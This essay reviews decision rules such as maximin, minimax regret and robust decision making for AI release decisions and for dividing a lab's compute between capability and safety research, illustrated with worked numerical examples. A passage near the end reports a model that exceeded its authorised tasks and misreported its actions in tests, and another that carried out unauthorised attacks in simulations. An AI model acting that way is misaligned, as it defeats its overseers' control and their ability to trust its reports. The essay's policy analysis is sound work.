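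Sunstein's main objection is that the second condition rarely holds when people disagree about regulation. Eliminating the worst outcomes from AI would also lose very large gains in health, safety and income. He imagines a technology that could produce net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it. Minimax regret handles this case better, because the maximum regret is $2 billion for banning the technology and only $10 million for allowing it.

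Another of his objections also applies to minimax regret. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each preventable at a high cost. If it followed maximin, it could use up its resources on the first few and have nothing left for serious hazards that were 90% likely. Similarly, a developer that lists the same catastrophe for every new system and uses minimax regret each time will never release anything.

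Critics of maximin often say that it requires infinite risk aversion, and that nobody would give up great wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Sunstein thinks this objection fails because it assumes a probability that the regulator is supposed not to know. This is probably the best reply defenders of maximin have.

However, Sunstein also thinks complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare. A regulator may know only that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. In the three-state release example, that would be enough to justify staging, because withholding is better only above 13%. A range from 5% to 30% would not be enough to choose between them. When the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, Sunstein accepts strong protective measures, even at the risk of taking too many precautions.

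Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, is more worried about the opposite mistake. He agrees that maximin is a "blunt tool" when precautions are expensive. But officials who insist on numbers may push catastrophes to the margins of their analysis simply because nobody can quantify them. He favours showing decision makers the best and worst plausible results of each option and asking how pessimistic they want to be. If *α* is the weight on the worst result, the score of an option is

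$$\alpha \times \text{worst payoff} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best payoff}$$

If its list included the catastrophe but not the attack, the developer would release the system when *α* was below about 0.04, withhold it when *α* was above about 0.26, and stage the release in between. No value of *α* is obviously correct, but Farber argues that politicians and the public can at least understand what they are choosing.

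Farber relates this method to regret because it gives some weight to missing the best result. But it differs from minimax regret because a disaster that no option affects can change the choice, as it can under maximin.

He also describes Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts test a plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and redesign it. In the release example, they would find that staging fails if the first users can cause the catastrophe, and might suggest closer monitoring or a different group of first users. This seems more useful than repeatedly ranking the same three options.

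### Forecasts that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their site AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that regulators have no good reason to trust forecasts of human extinction from AI, because forecasters have no similar past events from which to estimate a rate and no reliable theory from which to calculate one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median was 3% for these experts and 0.38% for people with a record of forecasting well.

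A forecaster's good record on other questions does little to show that their probabilities for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is always right, except that they never give a probability below 1%, even to much rarer events. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one.

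The width of the range matters more when the stakes are higher. A developer in the three-state example would stage the release at any chance of catastrophe from 0.25% to 12%. But if staging lost 10,000 in the catastrophe instead of 200, withholding would be better if the chance were above about 0.3%, so estimates from the same range would support opposite choices. The tournament's forecasts were not about any single release and are now four years old, so a developer could not simply use them in this calculation.

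Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they restrict, and that a probability forecasters cannot justify is not an explanation. They compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Minimax regret is even more open to this problem than expected utility, because a loss can outweigh everything else once it is listed as possible, without anyone having to claim that it has even a tiny chance of happening. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

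In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published on the legal site Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) argues that his opponents' standard of justification would invalidate many existing laws, and that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. He recommends maximin when a new technology creates a substantial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, though he accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it blocked were likely to outweigh the harms.

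Tokson also thinks that forecasters can estimate the risk in parts, by multiplying the probabilities that somebody will build an AI system more capable than humans, that its goals will conflict with human interests, and that extinction will follow. There is relevant evidence for each part, such as past progress in AI and the extinction of species displaced by more capable ones. But if each probability could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%, about as wide as the range that Narayanan and Kapoor complained of.

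Tokson's best point is that the lack of a precise probability is not a reason to do nothing. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that uncertainty should also make them less confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk, and suggests looking for policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof, particularly when the downsides are large and fall unevenly.

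Taken strictly, their test would reject staging in the release example, because staging earns 30 less than releasing if the system is sound. It would allow a safety test that improved the product enough to be worth running even if the system were sound. Most people could agree on measures like that. They disagree mainly about measures that are worthwhile only if the danger is real, and it is hard to decide on those without judging how likely the danger is.

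The debate so far assumes that the catastrophe in question is known. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that nobody may have imagined many of the harms from advanced AI. They propose that one group regularly write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

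Under minimax regret, the first half of this proposal would be risky without the second. Every new scenario could raise the maximum regret of some option, so a productive group of writers would soon come up with one extreme enough to determine the choice. The underwriters could prevent this by recommending that the decision maker drop scenarios that are too implausible, or give them less weight. But they would still have to judge events with no precedent, so their estimates could be as unreliable as the forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

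### Release decisions in 2026

AI companies have mostly avoided relying on probabilities by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or stop a release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, support this for now because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that limit to help choose the thresholds. American aviation rules set a limit of this kind, allowing at most one failure that prevents safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. Minimax regret cannot use such a limit because it ignores how often a harm occurs.

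In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that companies apply capability thresholds inconsistently and often leave no margin for error in their tests. They also doubt that safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release, can deal with risks that nobody has identified. A low maximum regret has the same weakness because its calculation leaves out unidentified risks.

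In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive work, but it did not base this decision on such a threshold. The model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company restricted access because defenders could use these abilities to fix software, but attackers could use them too. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction, and Anthropic judged those risks to be low.

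Anthropic's choice resembles the four-state example, although Anthropic explained it by the model's abilities rather than by a calculation of regret. Releasing the model to everyone could have helped attackers, while keeping it from everyone would have left defenders without a useful tool. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders, which is quite different from giving it to a random share of users, as in Manski's formula. This approach only works if those defenders keep the model secure.

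The restriction was also meant to give trusted teams extra time, which the software developer Simon Willison thought was a reasonable trade-off. He quoted Anthropic's statement that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely at scale. Nine weeks later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions.

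A temporary restriction can have much less regret than a permanent one. Suppose that releasing a sound system yields 100 over a year, and that the developer waits nine weeks to build safeguards and look for ordinary flaws. If the system is sound, the regret of waiting is about 17. If the system could cause the catastrophe and the safeguards fail one time in ten, the expected loss is 100, the same as the regret of permanently withholding a sound system. On these numbers, waiting has a smaller maximum regret than permanent withholding only if the safeguards would stop the catastrophe more than nine times in ten.

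It is hard to say whether Anthropic waited too long or not long enough, because there might have been no major attacks even without the restriction, and a longer delay might not have prevented an attack after June.

OpenAI had a different problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks and misreported its actions in some tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it within its limits. OpenAI decided that the model had not met its standard and shelved the release.

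Weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and says OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. So OpenAI was willing to release a model that had dangerous abilities with safeguards in place, but not a later model that was worse at staying within its instructions. Safeguards designed to stop users from misusing a model may be less effective when the model exceeds its instructions on an ordinary task.

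The earlier release also meant that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra deprived customers only of the improvement over a model they already had. In an invented example, releasing a developer's first system gains 100 if the system is sound and loses 60 if it is flawed, so releasing has the smaller maximum regret. If releasing an upgrade gains only 20 over the existing system but could still lose 60, withholding has the smaller maximum regret. A developer may therefore have good reason to be stricter about an upgrade than about the first system of its kind, even if the danger is the same.

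But the model that customers keep using may have problems too. Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Scoring withholding an upgrade as 0 in every state would leave out the harm the existing model could still do.

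## What do regret-based and worst-case models say about AI policy?

Economists have also begun to model rules that would govern an AI lab through a year or more of rapid progress, rather than the release of a single system. Few of these models seem to use regret. The main exception is Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses minimax regret to divide a lab's computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. Dominitz and Manski's 2025 paper on superintelligence gives the minimax regret formula, but applies it to prediction and the choice of treatments, not to AI policy.

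### Dividing a lab's computing power

In Gan's model, a regulator decides how a lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At "full speed", meaning without regulation, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. That takes 18 months at full speed, and the lab's computing power doubles every six months.

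The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, if it has not happened already, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

*F* is the level of capability, *h* is the danger of having a system of that level in use for a month, and *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable system. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves both dangers. Slower progress therefore exposes people to each system for longer, but gives safety research more time before the next system arrives.

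Gan takes the main risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 40% if companies had to make safety cases. Gan calls these figures judgements and says the results show what follows from them, not how likely a catastrophe is. To fit the model, Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance to 40%. This assumption makes safety research fairly productive in the model.

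The regulator wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might catch up in about a year.

Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research also hurts customers, because better models arrive later and the lab needs research compute for longer. If customers could use all the compute that becomes free at the end, the loss is smaller when the extra safety compute comes from them. If they could never use more than 45%, capability research should contribute too.

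When customers pay and the shares stay constant, safety gets 14.8% of compute and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. The chance falls to 51.0% if the lab starts by putting more than a third of its compute into safety and gradually reduces the share. Knowledge gained early protects against all later dangers, and customers give up less while models are weak and compute is scarce.

### Thirteen ways safety research might work

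All those figures assume that the regulator knows how safety research works. Gan then drops this assumption and lists 13 "technologies", which are the states in the regret calculation. One is the baseline, and nine change a single feature of it. Safety research may be a quarter, half or one and a half times as productive, or become more productive over time. Its results may lose half their value for stronger models. It may benefit from the growth of compute, or speed up capability research as a side effect. Danger may continue after the period ends, at either of two levels. The last three combine several changes.

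The regulator must choose constant shares *d* that respect both limits in every technology *θ*. If *P<sub>θ</sub>(d)* is the resulting chance of catastrophe, the regulator solves

$$\min_{d}\ \max_{\theta}\ \left[P_\theta(d) - \min_{d' \in D_\theta} P_\theta(d')\right]$$

where *D<sub>θ</sub>* contains the constant shares that would respect the limits in technology *θ*. Regret is therefore the extra chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, compared with what a fully informed regulator could achieve.

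Gan searched 11,804 combinations of shares. If customers can use all the freed compute, the chosen rule gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. The table shows its results in seven of the technologies.

| Technology | Risk at full speed | Risk under the rule | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| Quarter of baseline productivity | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
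| Safety benefits from growing compute | 59.22% | 35.23% | 0.00 |
| Danger continues at its final level | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |
| Safety work speeds up capabilities | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Low productivity, fading knowledge, faster capabilities | 98.64% | 98.06% | 0.24 |
| Safety benefits from compute and speeds up capabilities | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |

The rule's maximum regret is 5.90 points, and all its regret comes from the three technologies in which safety work speeds up capabilities. In the other ten, no other rule searched does better, to two decimal places, so maximising expected utility over those ten would lead to practically the same choice whatever their probabilities. In the British capacity calculation, by contrast, two extreme scenarios determined the answer.

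If customers can never use more than 45% of compute, the chosen shares are 41% for capability research, 14% for safety and 45% for customers. The maximum regret is then 4.86 points, but it is at most 0.15 points when safety work does not speed up capabilities. Taking all the extra compute from customers would raise the maximum regret to 8.92 points.

In the technologies with this side effect, each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. Customers get better models sooner, so they lose less under the rule than the limit allows. A regulator who knew the side effect existed would increase safety research until customers' losses reached the limit. A regulator who must commit in advance can't do that, because customers would lose too much if the side effect turned out not to exist.

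Most of the regret therefore comes from a missed opportunity, since the side effect raises the risk under the rule only from 58.05% to 58.68%. Learning in advance whether the side effect exists would cut the maximum regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. This is a good reason to study the side effect first, although Gan's comparison assumes that the study would be free and always right.

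### Low regret and high risk

If danger continues at its final level, the rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe and has no regret, because none of the other rules does better. A regulator who saw only the regret might think the policy was working well.

This result is partly due to the list of options. Every rule requires development to finish within 30 months, so the regulator can't stop at a safer level of capability. Stopping would be an obvious option to consider, since a catastrophe is almost certain otherwise. Adding it could make the regret of the chosen rule very large.

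Measuring regret in percentage points also makes differences look small when catastrophe is nearly certain. For the technology with a regret of 0.24 points, an informed choice would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1.94% to 2.18%, a relative increase of 12%. For the technology with the largest regret, it would raise that chance from 63.82% to 69.72%, a relative increase of 9%. Gan acknowledges that measuring regret by accumulated danger could change the ranking of rules in the most dangerous cases.

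### What the list leaves out

The 13 technologies share assumptions about how danger grows with capability, how quickly extra safety compute becomes less useful, and how much customers value the services they lose. None of them makes safety research nearly useless. If customers can't use more than 45% of compute and productivity is below 13.6% of the baseline, all the extra safety compute should still come from customers, although the chosen rule cuts capability research. If nobody learned anything from safety research, slowing capability research to make room for it would increase the risk, because people would be exposed to each system for longer without gaining protection.

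The regulator in this exercise must also use constant shares. In the baseline, concentrating safety research early lowers the risk by 6.67 points compared with a constant share. That is more than the maximum regret of 5.90, so this restriction may do more harm than not knowing the technology.

The model has only one lab, which has no aims of its own, and the regulator can see exactly how it uses its compute. A real lab might relabel capability work as safety work to meet a quota. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but that estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026.

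Gan's robustness checks cover some of these gaps. In the baseline, safety compute is better taken from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute at the end. This threshold stays between 61.8% and 65.3% when Gan changes how danger divides between using systems and developing them, how late it arrives, or how much a pause helps. Replacing the 75% chance of catastrophe with 25% leaves the threshold unchanged, though the risk under the best plan that takes compute from customers falls from 51% to 14%.

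Other inputs can reverse that answer. If capability research uses more than 64% of compute at full speed, it should give up some compute no matter how much customers could use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%, but the advice to take compute from customers may already be wrong for at least one leading lab. The answer also changes if the value of each additional service to customers falls quickly, because taking compute from customers who have little left then does more harm.

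Across 12 such variations, the maximum regret stays below 1.2 points when safety work doesn't speed up capabilities and is between 7.2 and 10.7 points when it does. Gan also checked the calculations with independent numerical methods, which confirmed that the program solves the equations accurately. As Gan says, these checks can't validate the assumptions about danger or about how productive safety research is.

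### Promises that must hold in the worst case

A regulator could promise that the danger will stay below a fixed level instead of minimising regret. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise both a cap of around 1% on the monthly danger and a delay of no more than 12 months. The promises must hold for every level of safety productivity that the regulator can't rule out.

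Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all the lab's compute and baseline productivity, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the total would be roughly 17 months. The lab has 30 months at most, so safety research must be at least 57% as productive as in the baseline. It must be more productive than that because development needs compute too.

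A lab could keep both promises by working only on safety at first and then developing its systems at the usual pace. Waiting makes this easier because if the lab's compute quadruples in a year, an eighth of it will then support as much research as half did before. This plan requires productivity at most 21% above the minimum that any plan would need. If the lab has exactly the productivity the plan requires, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get nothing for the first two years.

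If the regulator thinks safety research might have only half the baseline productivity, no plan is guaranteed to keep both promises. Minimax regret still selects a rule, but that rule leaves a 97% chance of catastrophe if productivity is a quarter of the baseline. Finding that no plan works is arguably more useful, because the regulator then knows it must accept more delay or danger, or look for other options.

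### Limits or taxes

In these two models, the regulator commits to a policy before learning anything. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) instead studies a regulator who learns as a firm expands a new technology. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm can't undo an expansion. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator at every stage but is less cautious, perhaps because other people would bear much of the harm.

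The regulator assigns a probability to the technology being beneficial, but doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how cautious it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives society the highest expected payoff in the worst case over these two unknowns. The criterion is therefore maximin with respect to the firm and expected utility with respect to the technology.

The recommended policy is an "adaptive sandbox", in which the firm can expand untaxed up to a limit but not beyond it. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and moves the limit as it learns more.

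The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no policy can guarantee a better result than direct control by the regulator. The sandbox gives the same guarantee. If the firm reaches the limit, the result is the same as under direct control. If the firm stops earlier, it has learned something discouraging, and a more cautious regulator with the same information would have stopped too.

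An invented example shows how a tax can fail. A firm can expand a product in two stages. If the product is safe, the firm and society each gain 10 per stage. If it is dangerous, society loses 40 in the first stage and 90 in the second, while the firm loses only 10 in each. Society benefits from the first stage if the chance of safety is above 80%, and from the second only if it is above 90%. Without a tax, the firm would go ahead with either stage if the chance of safety is above 50%. A tax of 6 per stage raises the firm's threshold to 80%, which is right for the first stage but too low for the second.

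Suppose both sides start out 82% confident that the product is safe, and the first stage goes well. The firm becomes 85% confident and pays the tax to go on to the second stage, which has an expected loss of 5 for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern "weak optimism" and prove that it is the worst case for a wide class of taxes. It is most plausible when disasters are rare, because every month without one makes the firm a little more confident. A tax of 8 on the second stage would stop this firm, but it wouldn't stop a firm that stood to lose only 2 from a dangerous product.

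The regulator, who has learned nothing new, could forbid the second stage, but this would also stop a firm that has good reason to be 99% confident. The table compares the limit with the tax of 6 by society's expected payoff from the second stage alone, allowing for the chance that the firm learns of the danger and stops.

| Firm's confidence if it finds no danger | Payoff with limit | Payoff with tax | Regret with limit | Regret with tax |
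|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 | −4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Koh and Sanguanmoo's maximin criterion selects the limit, because the limit's worst payoff is 0. Minimax regret selects the tax, because the tax has a maximum regret of 4.8, compared with 7.5 for the limit. The case for limits over taxes therefore depends partly on choosing maximin over minimax regret. If the second stage of a dangerous product cost society 900 instead of 90, the tax would have a much larger maximum regret than the limit, and both criteria would select the limit.

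Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the objection that a strict limit gives up too much. They reply that a regulator who learns quickly can soon raise the limit, and that one who learns slowly risks unbounded losses without a limit. The second point is persuasive for technologies that could do far more harm than good, but less so when the potential harm and benefit are similar in size.

They also advise against subsidising expansion within the limit, since a firm that is paid to expand has less reason to stop after bad news. Phased drug trials resemble their proposal, because a company can stop at any point but needs permission before giving the drug to more people.

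The guarantee covers mistakes about the firm but not about the technology. In the example, the regulator allows the first stage because it believes there is an 82% chance of safety. If the true chance were 60%, that stage would have an expected loss of 10, which the limit would not prevent.

### Keeping options open

Some harms become visible only with time, however carefully a firm expands. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) therefore let the firm and the regulator learn by waiting as well as by expanding. They recommend limiting how far the firm can expand in each period, which keeps open the option of stopping later. The regulator revises the limit as evidence arrives.

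In the example above, carrying out both stages immediately has an expected payoff of −7 for society. If a year's delay would reveal whether the product was safe, the firm could wait and proceed only if it was safe, for an expected payoff of 16.4 minus the loss from the delay. If the firm carried out the first stage while it waited, the figure would be 9.2, because it couldn't undo the harm of a dangerous product.

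Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only the speed limit gives the best guarantee while leaving the regulator no reason to abandon it later. Minimax regret often selects plans that the decision-maker later has reason to abandon, as the developer did after a safety test.

Waiting is much less valuable if people learn nothing from it. Koh and Sanguanmoo suspect that this is often true of AI, since people may learn little from today's systems about whether much more powerful ones will be safe. A regulator might then have to pay for research instead of relying on the firm's experience. People may also make the technology safer over time, which is another argument for a speed limit.

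A regulator that delays can lose some of its options. In Gan's scenario, a rival could catch up in about a year, and the regulator could then no longer set the pace. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. But their work on weak optimism shows why a period without significant harm may not be enough to justify the next step.

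### Testing policies in many simulated futures

Cai calls uncertainty deep when nobody can assign a particular probability distribution to the models, scenarios or parameter values. Robust Decision Making, a RAND method that Farber describes, is one response. To apply it to AI governance, an analyst could simulate developers, governments and users who follow different rules and react to one another, and vary the assumptions about technical progress, enforcement and public reactions. The analyst would naturally record safety, delay, cost and fairness separately, because people disagree about how to weigh them.

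Gan's search is a small version of this, with about 153,000 combinations of rules and technologies. But all of them use the same basic equations, and the rival never reacts. Simulating more agents would let the rival react, but it would require many more assumptions about behaviour, often with little evidence to support them. If every simulated government enforced its rules perfectly, for example, running more simulations would not show the effects of imperfect enforcement.

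Minimax regret also uses very little of the output of so many simulations, because it compares policies only by their largest regret. Suppose one policy has a regret of 6 in one of 13 futures and none in the rest, while another has a regret of 5 in all 13. Minimax regret selects the second policy, although the first is better in 12 of the futures.

Average regret would favour the first policy, but it depends on how finely the analyst divides the futures, as does expected utility with equal probabilities. Gan's rule has an average regret of about 0.9 points if all 13 technologies count equally.

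An analyst using Robust Decision Making would look instead at where Gan's rule fails. If customers can use all the freed compute, the rule leaves the chance of catastrophe above 50% in 10 of the 13 technologies. In the other three, safety research is either more productive than in the baseline or benefits from the growth of compute. So the rule depends heavily on safety research going well, which can't be seen from its maximum regret of 5.90 points. The analyst could then move safety research earlier or allow development to stop, and could add some of the technologies Gan left out.
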